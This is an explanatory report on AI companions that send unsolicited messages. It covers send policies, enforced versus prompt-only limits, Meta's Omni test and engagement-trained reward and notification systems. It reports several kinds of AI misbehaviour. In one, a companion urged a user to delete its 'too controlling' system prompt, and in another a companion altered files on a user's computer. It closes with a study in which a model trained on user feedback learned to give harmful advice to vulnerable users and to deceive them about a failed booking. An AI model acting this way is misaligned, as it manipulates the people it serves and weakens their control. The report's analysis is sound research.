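# AI companions that message users first, and limits on inducing people to return

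## Background: AI companions, outreach and gambling inducements

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a company offers, or a person uses, mainly for an ongoing personal relationship rather than for tasks. The relationship may resemble a friendship, a romance or a mentorship. The developer adds a persona and a memory of the user to a large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT. Unlike ordinary chatbots, which reply when someone writes to them, many companions also message users first.

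Some AI companion apps send push notifications in the companion's voice to users who have been away. *When Love-Bombing Is a Feature, Not a Red Flag*, an article from EndTAB, an organisation that works against abuse through technology, lists "I miss you so much. Where have you been?" among the push messages of popular companion apps. The article does not name the apps, so it is thin evidence for how common such messages are. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives a better documented case, from an interview with a 21-year-old woman who had a companion on Character.AI, one of the largest companion platforms. When she went to the city where her boyfriend lived, the companion sent notifications to her phone, including "Hey, where are you?" and "I could be better."

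### What counts as unsolicited outreach

Unsolicited outreach is a message the system sends when the user has neither just written to it nor asked for the message. It is easy to confuse with a reply that prolongs a chat, a reminder the user requested, or an ordinary app notification. A limit that does not distinguish between them will either block messages people want or miss the ones that cause concern.

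A companion can press a user to continue, or to come back, while the user is still in the conversation. One man whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed would sign off to go to school, and his companion would answer that "when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went." This encourages him to return, but it is a reply to something he has just written. Goodbyes matter to companies because, as the Harvard Business School researcher Julian De Freitas points out in Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), a farewell gives the app a voluntary signal that its user is about to go. Outreach differs from these replies because it reaches someone who has already left, perhaps on purpose.

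Some cases are borderline. Another of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees logged back in after several years, and her companion greeted her with "it's been so long. I've missed you." The same words could appear in an outreach message, but she had already opened the app herself, so the greeting did not prompt this return.

Someone who asks an assistant to remind them about their tablets at nine can judge the reminder by whether it was useful. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, observe that a companion's "thinking of you" message can't be judged this way, because it was never supposed to be useful. Turning it down may feel more like rebuffing somebody than switching off a feature. An intermediate case is a user who mentions an exam on Friday and gets a message on Friday evening asking how it went. That message is outreach because the user didn't request it, but it may be very welcome,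 so "unsolicited" does not mean "unwanted".

An ordinary app notification comes from the company and concerns the product, such as an upcoming subscription renewal or a new feature. Outreach is written in the companion's voice and draws on its relationship with the user. Both may appear as the same banner on a locked screen, so people confuse them and app settings often group them together. Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications*, a help page for one of the oldest companion apps, says that users who turn notifications on will receive messages from their Replika "throughout the day", including follow-ups on past conversations and check-ins on how they feel.

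Turning on notifications is better seen as permission to use a channel than as a request for any particular message. If it counted as a request, hardly any outreach would be unsolicited. The permission can also be weak. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), which examined five popular companion apps, reports that two of them, Linky and Paradot, reward users with in-app currency for enabling notifications.

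The send policy is the rule or learned model that decides whether and when a message goes out. It can be as simple as sending a message after 24 hours of silence. In other designs, a program starts the language model on a schedule while the user is away, and on each of these timed wake-ups the model may produce a message or nothing. A developer who wants at most one message a day can use an enforced limit, in which program code counts the messages and blocks the second, whatever the model outputs. With an instructed limit, the only restraint is a line in the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) telling it to write no more than once a day, so the limit holds only if the model follows it. The user cannot tell from the chat which kind of limit is in place. Developers often use a reward model, a separate model that has learned to score outputs, to train a chatbot or to select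 among its possible replies.

### Who offers companions and how they earn money

Some companies sell only companions. Replika and Nomi centre on a one-to-one relationship with a character the user designs, while Character.AI hosts more than 18 million characters that its users make for one another. Large technology firms offer companions too. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a sharply critical report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists companions from Meta on Facebook and Instagram and a companion mode for paying subscribers of xAI's Grok. Other people make their own companions by giving a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude a persona and a memory, and keep up the relationship themselves, as Feng and colleagues describe.

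The basic version of a commercial companion is often free. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), an overview for the advertising trade, reports that Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for its paid tier and cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe. At that price and rate, a hundred users bring in less than $50 a month in subscriptions. Companies can earn money from the remaining users only in other ways, nearly all of which require those users to open the app. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined sell an in-app currency, which users spend on things like clothes for the character or better AI-generated content. HiWaifu, one of the five, plays a full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat. A newer source of revenue is advertising inside the conversation.

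Companies have a reason to want absent users back whether they earn money from advertisements or subscriptions, but the reason is more immediate with advertisements. Someone who stops opening a free app with advertisements brings in no revenue, whereas an absent subscriber keeps paying for a while and may then cancel.

Companies measure their success at this by retention, the share of users who use a product a given number of days after starting. If 1,000 people install an app on the same day and 150 of them open it thirty days later, its day-30 retention is 15%. If a message on day 29 brings back 20 more, retention rises to 17%, whether those 20 people were glad to hear from their companion or had been trying to stay away from it.

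Companion apps earn modest sums by the technology industry's standards, but their revenue is growing quickly. Rijo, citing the app analytics firm Appfigures, reports that 337 active companion apps were earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of which had appeared that year. Consumers spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025, 64% more than a year earlier, and the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. In the first half of 2026, romantic and adult companion apps alone earned $162.8 million, about twice what the whole category earned a year earlier, if the two figures are comparable.

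It is harder to say how many people use companions, because surveys ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4%, or roughly ten million people, said they used them for companionship. Younger adults are much more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support, and one in five of those under 30 say they get it, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

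Teenagers report far more use. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. "Regular" meant a few times a month or more, according to Claypool's account of the survey, and only a third of the teenagers used companions for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation. Rauh and colleagues also cite a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. The gap between that figure and Pew's 10% is too wide to be explained by Americans being unusual. Question wording and the choice of respondents must account for much of it, and Pew's figure is the safer one to use for American adults.

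Companies report even larger figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that some companion services report tens of millions of active users. According to Rijo, Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly active users as of spring 2026. The company behind Xiaoice, a Chinese companion that Microsoft launched in 2014 and later spun out, claims about 660 million users, but nobody has audited that number.

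General assistants are moving in the same direction. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* described Meta's tests of chatbots that send a follow-up message without a prompt. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, the personal agents inside ChatGPT, to subscribers who pay $20 a month; until then users had needed a $100 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported for *Fortune* that Dots can proactively browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has connected. Taking such actions is not quite the same as writing to a silent user to ask where they have been. But an agent that works while its user is away will often have something to report, and once it can send those reports, it could easily send messages unrelated to any task. A limit that covers only products sold as companions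 may therefore miss some of the messages it is meant to restrict.

### Three terms from gambling regulation

An inducement is an offer or message meant to get someone to start, continue or resume using a product. Familiar examples in gambling are the free bets and bonus credit that betting companies email to customers who have not played for a month. Gambling regulators usually restrict who may receive these offers and on what terms, rather than banning them outright.

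Outreach is contact that the companion starts, and an inducement is anything meant to bring the user back, so the two can overlap. Rauh and colleagues record that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. This is an inducement even if no character writes anything. A companion's birthday greeting is outreach but may not be an inducement. A message such as "I miss you so much" is harder to classify because it offers no money, credit or discount. If it brings the user back, it does so by making them feel that somebody is waiting.

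Under self-exclusion, a customer who wants to stop asks the provider to refuse them service and send them no marketing for a set period, and the provider must honour the request. The set period is important because people ask for exclusion when they are thinking clearly, so that it will still bind them when their resolve is weaker. If they change their minds the next night, the account stays closed. Deleting an app gives no such protection, because anyone can reinstall it in a minute.

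A vulnerability flag is a mark on an account showing that the customer may be at risk of harm. It is based on the customer's behaviour or on something they have disclosed, and they do not have to ask for it. Regulators more often write of "indicators of harm", such as rising deposits or long sessions late at night, and the company flags the account once enough of these appear. The flag triggers a duty, which might be to contact the customer, stop sending offers or close the account. Without such a duty, a marketing department could use the flag to pick out the people most likely to respond to offers.

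AI companion companies are comparable to betting companies because both can profit from bringing back someone who is trying to stop. A customer whose account goes inactive may be busy, bored or determined to stop, but their daily activity looks the same in each case. The same automatic message goes to all of these customers, and it comes at a bad time for those who have decided to stop. If they were heavy users, they are also among the most profitable customers to win back.

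With a companion, the invitation also comes from the character the user is trying to leave. A 20-year-old user of the Chinese app Maoxiang told Chen and Hiniker that her companion's unprompted messages might partly be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting." She recognized the commercial motive but still felt drawn to the companion, saying in the same answer that it might be the one who needed company more.

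It is open to dispute whether AI companions resemble gambling closely enough for its rules to apply to them. Replika advertises an AI that follows up on what its users tell it, nudges them to contact the people in their lives and sends them a poem "just because". Some users want these messages, and a poem is not much like a free bet. The practical question is whether a regulator could define self-exclusion, vulnerability flags and limits on inducements for AI companions, whether a developer could build them into the send policy, and whether an outsider could check that the messages stop.

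## How a companion decides to write first

A trigger, such as a timer running out, starts the process of writing to an absent user. The program or the model then decides whether to write. If so, the model drafts the text from what the system has stored about the user, and the program delivers it. The user's reply, or lack of one, may change when the next message goes out. Companies that sell companions rarely publish the code for this process, so the best evidence on how it works comes from open-source projects.

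Feng and colleagues inspected twelve of these projects in the autumn of 2026. They compared four companion systems with four assistants built on the same mechanisms, and also looked at one project that serves both purposes and three components that developers plug into other systems. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom called the companion a romantic partner. The researchers read the code and prompts but never ran the systems, so they can report how the systems are configured but not how they behave in use. The study didn't cover commercial apps, which may work differently. The researchers picked the twelve from 93 eligible projects partly for their contrasts, so the study can't show how common any design is.

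### Triggers and reasons to write

An add-on called dylan-heartbeat starts the model once the user has been silent for a set time. A companion called pulse runs a timer, or heartbeat, that restarts whenever the user is active. Events can also trigger a companion. Psycheros, for example, can start when a file changes or another program sends it a signal.

After a trigger, the companions and assistants use different criteria to decide whether to write. The assistants require a message to be useful. Sentient uses a model to decide whether a suggestion is worth sending, based on the timing, the user's priorities and its earlier suggestions. GAIA acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, so a user's passing remark that she ought to ring her sister would not prompt a message about it.

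Companions can message users without having a task to do. N.E.K.O, for example, invites users to play mini-games. According to Miru's prompt, silence may signal restraint, a long absence may signal coldness, and a long silence or an unanswered message is a reason to send a light greeting. While the app is running, Miru also updates estimates of its own mood and the user's as the absence grows.

Eight hours of silence look the same to the program whether the user is at work or upset, so the silence alone can't support the emotional reading that Miru's prompt supplies. Unlike an assistant, which has nothing to send when it has no open tasks, a companion that treats absence as a reason to write nearly always has one, and has more reason the longer the user stays away.

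The systems also differ in the memories they draw on to write the message. Under GAIA's instructions, only the user's own statements count as evidence about her, which keeps the model's guesses from becoming stored facts. Miru stores the model's impressions of the user, including her habits and emotional triggers. If the model concludes from one bad evening that she is lonely on Sundays, it could write to her every Sunday based on a guess she never confirmed, and the message would not reveal where the idea came from.

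Unrequested activity can also be very welcome when it draws on the companion's memory of the user. One woman whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website, and she was moved when she saw this. She had set up the wake-up herself, but she felt that the companion had chosen what to do with it. Telling users that a timer triggered a message may therefore do little to reduce its appeal.

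### Who has the final say

In some systems, the model proposes a message but program code can block it. Miru checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers anything. N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye, and Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours. However, if a background run starts by mistake in GAIA, the prompt instructs the model to stop without notifying the user, but no code enforces this.

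The add-on dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default. To stay silent, the model has to output a specific "no action" marker, and the program normally pushes any other text to the user's phone without review. If the model wrote "She's probably busy, so I'll leave her alone" but omitted the marker, the user would most likely receive that sentence as a notification.

Anyone investigating a complaint about an unwanted message would therefore need to look for different causes depending on the system. With Miru or Sentient, the developer's checks probably did not cover the situation. With GAIA, the model probably ignored its instructions, and the investigator would have to test how often that happens. With dylan-heartbeat, the system may have worked as designed.

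These differences don't depend on whether a system is a companion or an assistant. Two of the companions have firm checks in code, while GAIA, an assistant, relies partly on its prompt to limit its messages. A rule based on the assumption that assistants are quieter because of their purpose would not account for this.

### Planning a message and cancelling it

A system may also prepare a message well in advance, and the message can be out of date by the time the system sends it. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, gives the example of a user who says she has an interview tomorrow. The system plans to wish her luck in the morning. That evening she says the interview is off, but a simple timer would send the message anyway.

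Yang's framework keeps unsent messages in a queue that the model can revise. The queue holds two kinds of item. A "Send" item stores finished wording and suits short delays, such as a second message twenty seconds after the first. A "Reconsider" item stores only a time at which the model should reread the conversation and decide whether to write. It suits delays of hours or days, because text prepared that far ahead is likely to become wrong.

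When an item falls due, the model receives the latest conversation and must confirm, change, postpone or cancel the item. The program rejects any plan that leaves a due item unresolved. If the user writes while the model is planning, the program discards the plan and starts again with the new message included. Before sending any message that is not a reply to the user, the program also checks an outside permission, which can cover quiet hours, frequency limits and the user's consent. Whoever deploys the framework decides what that permission covers.

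A second timer, the "dialogue pacemaker", activates the model from time to time even when the queue is empty. In Yang's demonstration, the user asks for some space after the cancelled interview. The pacemaker fires that evening, and the model sends nothing. Two days later it fires again, and the model messages her to check in.

The framework also has an optional rule that Yang calls bounded silence. If the user switches it on, the program sets a deadline for the next contact. Once the deadline has passed and the outside permission allows contact, the program accepts only a plan from the model that contains a message. Each new message sets another deadline. With a deadline of three days, a user who never answered would get about ten messages a month, unless a separate limit on frequency stopped them.

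Bounded silence could also undermine a pause. A temporary restriction only postpones the required message, and the system triggers a new decision when the restriction ends. A user who blocked contact for thirty days but left the rule on could hear from the companion as soon as the block expired. Only switching the rule off clears the requirement. A developer could avoid the problem by making every pause also cancel the deadline.

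Yang has built a working prototype, but the evidence for it is a formal description and an example dialogue, not a trial with users. The prototype shows that a developer can reliably cancel outdated messages, but not whether people would want the remaining ones.

### After a refusal or a silence

Someone who declines a message will probably expect fewer of them, but the systems Feng and colleagues examined handle refusals differently. When a user turns down a mini-game, N.E.K.O waits longer before the next invitation. The assistant Leon first has a model judge whether the reply was a refusal. If it was, Leon makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA's prompt asks the model not to repeat an offer the user has declined.

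Miru's record of how the relationship has developed includes the user's responses to earlier outreach. These notes may influence the companion's behaviour for much longer than a waiting period would, and the researchers found no code that shows them to the user. A user who declines one message might not realise that she has also changed the companion's account of how close they are.

Ignoring a message is the easiest way to refuse it, but also the least reliable. Under Miru's prompt, an unanswered message can be a reason to send another. In Yang's framework, when bounded silence is on, an unanswered message starts the next countdown. A user who ignores messages to make them stop may therefore get more of them than one who says no.

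### One silent afternoon in two systems

Suppose a user writes at noon and does not open the app again until six. In pulse, her message restarts the heartbeat timer, which wakes the model at two o'clock if it is set to two hours and quiet mode is off. The prompt includes the current time and the time since she last wrote, and marks the older conversation as no longer live so that the model does not answer as if she had just spoken. It also gives the model four options: explore something, create something, contact the user or rest.

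If the model picks contact, the user gets a message she didn't ask for. If it picks rest, the program still saves a short note about the episode and gives it to the model at the next heartbeat. By six o'clock the companion has a record of its afternoon, which it can mention when she returns. She may get the impression that it has been living a life of its own, although the program woke the model only two or three times.

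Sentient also uses the same gap to maintain its records. Once the user has been idle for long enough, it can merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and update its general description of her. If one record puts her dentist's appointment on Tuesday and another on Thursday, the system would try to settle which is right. Sentient may therefore answer her differently later that day, without telling her what it has changed. A separate process may propose a suggestion, but code holds it back unless it scores above a threshold.

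Both systems ran a model while the user was away and saved the result, but only pulse gave the model the option of contacting her when it had no task to do. If neither system sent a message, the user could not tell that pulse had nearly sent one, and nor could a regulator who looked only at delivered messages.

### How enforced and instructed limits fail

When a model wakes often, even rare failures to follow an instructed limit add up. A model that wakes every hour will wake 720 times in thirty days. If it follows an instruction to stay quiet 99 times out of 100, it will still send about seven messages that it should not have. A limit enforced in the delivery code would block those messages.

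People can also delete an instruction. One interviewee told Feng and colleagues that she had deleted much of her system prompt at her companion's "strong suggestion", after it complained that the prompt was too controlling. Feng and colleagues don't say whether the deleted text limited messages, but a limit in the prompt could have been deleted the same way. Another woman found that her companion had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. She restricted it to read-only access, a limit that didn't depend on the companion following instructions.

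Enforced limits fail when they measure the wrong thing or cover too little. N.E.K.O's longer wait after a refusal applies to mini-game invitations, not to every kind of contact. Leon's code reliably reduces suggestions after a refusal, but only if a model has classified the reply as a refusal. If the user says "maybe later" and the model classifies that as interest, the code doesn't reduce suggestions. A button marked "stop messages" avoids this problem because no model has to interpret it.

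Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as configured rules instead of prompt instructions, and that they send a message only when the model explicitly chooses to. Both changes are modest. The second would reverse the default in dylan-heartbeat, so that no message is sent when the marker is missing.

A program can count messages, read a clock and check whether the user has pressed a button, but it can't as easily judge whether a message is needy or touches on a divorce that the user would rather not discuss. A developer could have a second model check each draft, but that model would make mistakes too. Limits on the number and timing of messages therefore belong in code, where outsiders can also test them, while limits on tone and subject will depend at least partly on a model's judgement.

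### Meta's Project Omni

The best-documented commercial limits on outreach come from a Meta project that Business Insider reported in July 2025. Meta was testing follow-up messages from characters made with AI Studio, its tool for building custom chatbots. Alignerr, a data-labelling company that worked on the project, knew it as Omni. Alignerr's guidelines, as Engadget quotes them, said the project would "provide value for users" and help improve "re-engagement and user retention". heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* includes a softer statement from Meta's spokesperson, who said that people could keep exploring their interests and have "more meaningful conversations".

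A character could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could then send one follow-up, and had to stop if the user did not answer. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, freelancers simulated the messages and rated them for relevance and friendliness. The article also says that characters were to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them.

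These limits would prevent some unwanted messages. Someone who tried a character once, sent two messages and lost interest would hear nothing more. The 14-day window rules out messages to people who left months ago, and the stop after one unanswered message prevents the repeated messages that Miru's prompt allows.

The threshold doesn't protect people who use a character too much, because it selects users who are already engaged. A man who has sent a character 200 messages a day for two weeks might decide on Monday to give it up. On Wednesday he would still be eligible for a follow-up, and far more likely to qualify than a casual user. The stop rule applies only after he ignores a message, so the character gets one attempt to change his mind even though he stopped writing on purpose. If he answers, the rule no longer applies to him.

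The rule on emotional topics has a similar gap. The character should not message a user about loneliness unless the user has confided in it about being lonely. Asking may be kind, since a friend would ask too, but the character may then send the most emotional messages to the users who have disclosed the most distress.

It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the single follow-up applies to each character or to the user as a whole. Under the first reading, someone who chats with ten characters could get ten messages. It is also unclear whether Meta enforced the numbers in code or only stated them in a prompt. An upper threshold that blocked unprompted messages to the heaviest users would have addressed the case of the man who quits on Monday, but none of the reported rules includes one.

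It is unclear whether the feature ever reached the public. Meta confirmed the test but declined to tell Business Insider which features were available. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) could not establish whether users were already seeing the messages. Meta does not appear to have since announced a general release or an end to the project.

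In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). Teenagers can chat only with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, according to a Meta help page. On 10 August 2026 Meta (2024) added a notice to its announcement of AI Studio, saying that people can no longer create or edit characters, but that existing characters and chats stay active and will move to newer models. The notice does not mention follow-up messages, so adults may still be chatting with characters that could send them.

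*Introducing Muse* (September 2026) describes Meta's newer proactive product, a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas." As with Sentient and GAIA, the stated reason for contacting users is that the message is meant to be useful.

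## What the system is rewarded for

A developer can describe a message as useful even when the system that sends it is tuned to bring people back. The developer of a companion that writes first can separately optimise what it says and when its send policy sends a message. For example, a company could train its companion's replies to keep people talking but send messages on a 24-hour timer. It could also send everyone a stock sentence at times chosen by a learned policy. The public evidence on replies comes mostly from chat apps, and the evidence on timing comes mostly from social networks.

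### Rewarding what the companion says

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. It published an early and unusually open account of training for engagement. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. To measure success without paying human graders, they used mean conversation length:

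MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|

Here D is a collection of chat sessions, |D| is the number of sessions, and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in session C. Three sessions with 4, 10 and 16 user messages have a mean conversation length of 10.

They then labelled each of the chatbot's past replies according to whether the user had kept chatting. For reply number i in a conversation of N turns, the label is:

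yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K

K is the number of further messages the user must send for a reply to count as engaging. (The paper's formula puts reply N − K + 1 in both classes, but the explanation of K implies that it should get a 0.) In a ten-turn conversation with K set to 2, the first eight replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. The label doesn't depend on why the user stopped. The last two replies get a 0 even if she stopped because her bus arrived, and nearly all the replies get a 1 even if she stayed up until three in the morning and regretted it.

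Chai trained GPT-2, a smaller language model, as a reward model to predict these labels from the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method is called best-of-N selection. Using sixteen drafts lengthened conversations by about a further 14%, but took more computation. The selection step doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, so an auditor who examined only the chatbot would miss the part of the system that favours longer conversations.

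Chai compared versions on live users in A/B tests, which assign people at random to one version or another. The retention tests used groups of about 10,000 new users and followed them for thirty days. Conversation length rose by as much as 70% and retention by more than 30%. Both figures are relative, so for every 100 people who used the app on day 30 without the reward model, about 130 did in a group of the same size with it.

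One of these experiments suggests that long conversations and return visits are less closely linked than they may seem. A reward model trained only on whether the conversation continued raised conversation length by 23.6% and day-30 retention by 12.1%. Another, trained on whether the user accepted the reply without asking for a new one, raised length by only 3.6% but retention by 24.7%. Combining the two labels raised retention by 30.3%. Much of the gain in retention may therefore have come from giving people fewer bad replies, which is hard to object to. But Chai did not measure whether users were glad they had come back, and the paper is unfinished in places, with an "X" in place of some results.

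Chai also used engagement to choose between whole systems. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) mixed the replies of three modest-sized models, each of which used the 2023 reward-model method. They judged the mixture better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 because users returned more and spent more time on the app. Even if none of the models had been trained to increase retention, choosing between systems this way would have favoured whichever one brought more people back.

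Meta's more recent work uses a similar approach on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the characters that people create in AI Studio and use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters during a test week, and depth is how much active users use them. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. To select training examples, Meta also used one model that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes and another that predicts a thumbs-up.

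Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The exception, version 12, lowered depth by 2.9%, even though Meta's reward model, trained on user traffic, scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Training had pushed the version toward replies that the reward model overrated, and its heavy use of emoji was one symptom. Meta afterwards treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This safeguard keeps the reward model from misjudging what engages people, but it does not protect users who become too engaged with the characters.

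### Rewarding when a message goes out

A send policy needs different training data, chiefly a record of past notifications and what users did next. Social networks have used reinforcement learning for this, a method in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time. At Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, set out to maximise the number of notifications that users open, with later ones counting for less:

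J(π) = E[ Σ γⁱ yᵢ ]

In this formula, π is the send policy, E is the average over users, and yᵢ is 1 if the user opens notification i and 0 if not. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later opens count. If γ is zero, only the current notification matters, and the best policy is to send everything, because only a sent notification can be opened. Withholding a notification can be the better choice only if the developer sets γ above zero.

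The most obvious later risk of annoying a user is that she disables notifications, so the company can no longer reach her that way. Twitter's policy accounted for a milder effect: people who had ignored several notifications in a row were less likely to open the next. It tracked how many in a row each user had opened or ignored. Each unwanted notification therefore reduced the value of later ones. The reward did not include whether users disabled notifications. Twitter monitored that separately, and it happened too rarely for the 33-day test to show a clear effect.

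The best learned policy sent 5.8% fewer notifications than Twitter's existing hand-tuned rule, and users opened a larger share of them. Daily active users rose by 0.2%, but the policy that sent everything raised them by 0.41%, or by 0.50% with a higher daily limit. A company that looked only at this number over a month would have chosen to send everything. The researchers preferred the learned policy because they also cared about the share of notifications people opened, though they acknowledged that opening a notification does not prove the user got anything out of it.

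LinkedIn rewarded visits to the site. Its earlier rule, as Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, explain, sent a notification if:

[P(visit | send) − P(visit | not send)] / P(visit | not send) > τ

The numerator is the extra chance of a visit that the notification creates. Dividing it by the chance of a visit without the notification adjusts for how active the user already is. Engineers set the threshold, τ, by experiment. The adjustment would matter a great deal for a companion because it can direct messages to users who have almost stopped visiting, perhaps deliberately. Suppose a message raises one user's chance of visiting from 20% to 26%, and another's from 2% to 4%. Their scores are 0.3 and 1.0, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the second user gets a message.

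Yuan and colleagues replaced this rule with a learned policy rewarded for each visit, including later ones. It raised sessions by 0.3% while sending 3.5% fewer notifications, and users unfollowed notifications 4.4% less often. The team noted that a developer could also penalize the policy when users disabled notifications, but the policy they launched was rewarded only for visits.

In *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a second LinkedIn team (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used a reward that added up three terms: site visits, predicted clicks, and an explicit penalty for each notification sent. The developers chose the weight on each term, and when they gave more weight to visits, the policies sent more notifications. LinkedIn rolled out the resulting system to all its users after a test in which visits rose slightly and notification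 volume fell by 1.7%.

The same test included a version that lacked a correction for overestimating the value of actions that are rare in its data. That version sent 7.7% more notifications than the old system, and fewer people used the site each week. An inspector who read only the reward formula could not have told which of the two policies LinkedIn was running, and would have had to count the messages to find out how many it sent.

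The main elements of these systems had changed little by 2025. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system for millions of users that can send a push notification, add a badge to the app's icon or do nothing. It takes into account how long the user has been away. It is rewarded for visits and penalized for the number of notifications it sends, and the penalty adapts to limit user fatigue.

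### IceBreaker: training the opening line

*ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) describes IceBreaker, a ByteDance system whose training shapes the words that start a conversation. That brings it closer to a companion that writes first. It was developed for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, where about a fifth of the people who opened the chatbot left without typing anything. IceBreaker shows users a short list of personal suggestions, such as which character from the anime *One Piece* a beginner could dress up as.

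The system first searches summaries of the user's past conversations for the interests most likely to draw her in. This step is trained on topics that users returned to in later sessions. A language model then writes candidate suggestions, and another model scores them on whether the user will engage and how many sessions will follow. ByteDance assembles lists that score well and cover varied topics, trains the writing model to produce lists like these rather than weaker ones, and repeats the process as users' interests change.

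In a test lasting more than a month, users clicked on the suggestions about 9.4% more often and used the chatbot on about 0.18% more days. (The abstract's figures are ten times as large because it uses percent signs where the results table uses parts per thousand.) The effect on active days is small, but ByteDance thought the system worth deploying.

IceBreaker's suggestions appear only after someone opens the app, so they are not unsolicited outreach. A developer could plausibly use the same method to write push notifications, since it predicts what will interest a particular person without any hint of what they want that day. The paper does not show that ByteDance has done so. Notifications would reach people who had no intention of opening the app, so the results might not carry over.

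### Whether to send: an invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a send policy evaluates one message. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of returning today if she gets no message and a 26% chance if her companion writes. The message adds 0.06 visits on average. Suppose there is also a 1% risk that she mutes the companion and, as a result, makes four fewer visits in the future. The expected loss is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 visits. The net gain is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 visits, which is above zero, so the policy sends the message.

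If a message raises a more responsive user's chance of returning by 15 percentage points and his risk of muting is the same, the gain is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. A policy that can send only a limited number of messages will choose him first, whether he enjoys them or is lonely and finds them hard to resist.

The result changes if the company penalizes visits the user later regrets, for example by scoring them −1 and good visits +1. If the first user regrets a third of her extra visits, the 0.06 becomes 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. Subtracting 0.04 for muting leaves −0.02, so the policy sends no message.

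| | First user | More responsive user |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits from the message | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Expected loss from muting | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Net value if every visit counts as good | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Net value if users regret a third of extra visits | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Net value if users regret 60% of extra visits | −0.05 | −0.07 |

For the first user, the expected reward for sending a message turns negative once she regrets more than about 17% of the extra visits. For the second, the threshold is about 37%. A modest level of regret is therefore enough to stop marginal messages, but the most responsive people keep getting messages until regret is common.

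The expected loss from muting also protects some users much better than others, because it depends on how many future visits the company stands to lose, and someone who has nearly left would make few. If muting would lose the company only half a visit, the expected loss is 0.005 visits, and a message is worth sending if it raises the chance of return by more than half a percentage point. A rule of this kind gives almost no protection to a user who is trying to quit and whom the company already expects to lose.

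### Learning whom to target

The send policy in this example favours responsive people because someone has estimated how each user responds. A language model can learn a similar distinction from feedback alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged harmful behaviour, and the rest preferred sound advice.

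Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot. It gave them harmful answers while treating everyone else properly. It learned to do this because treating the two groups differently earned the highest total rating, not because anyone had instructed it to look for vulnerable people.

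The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, helped little. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in one task it changed its form. A chatbot whose booking tool had failed stopped falsely claiming that the booking had gone through and started talking users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the model that targeted 2% of users, because most of its answers were fine.

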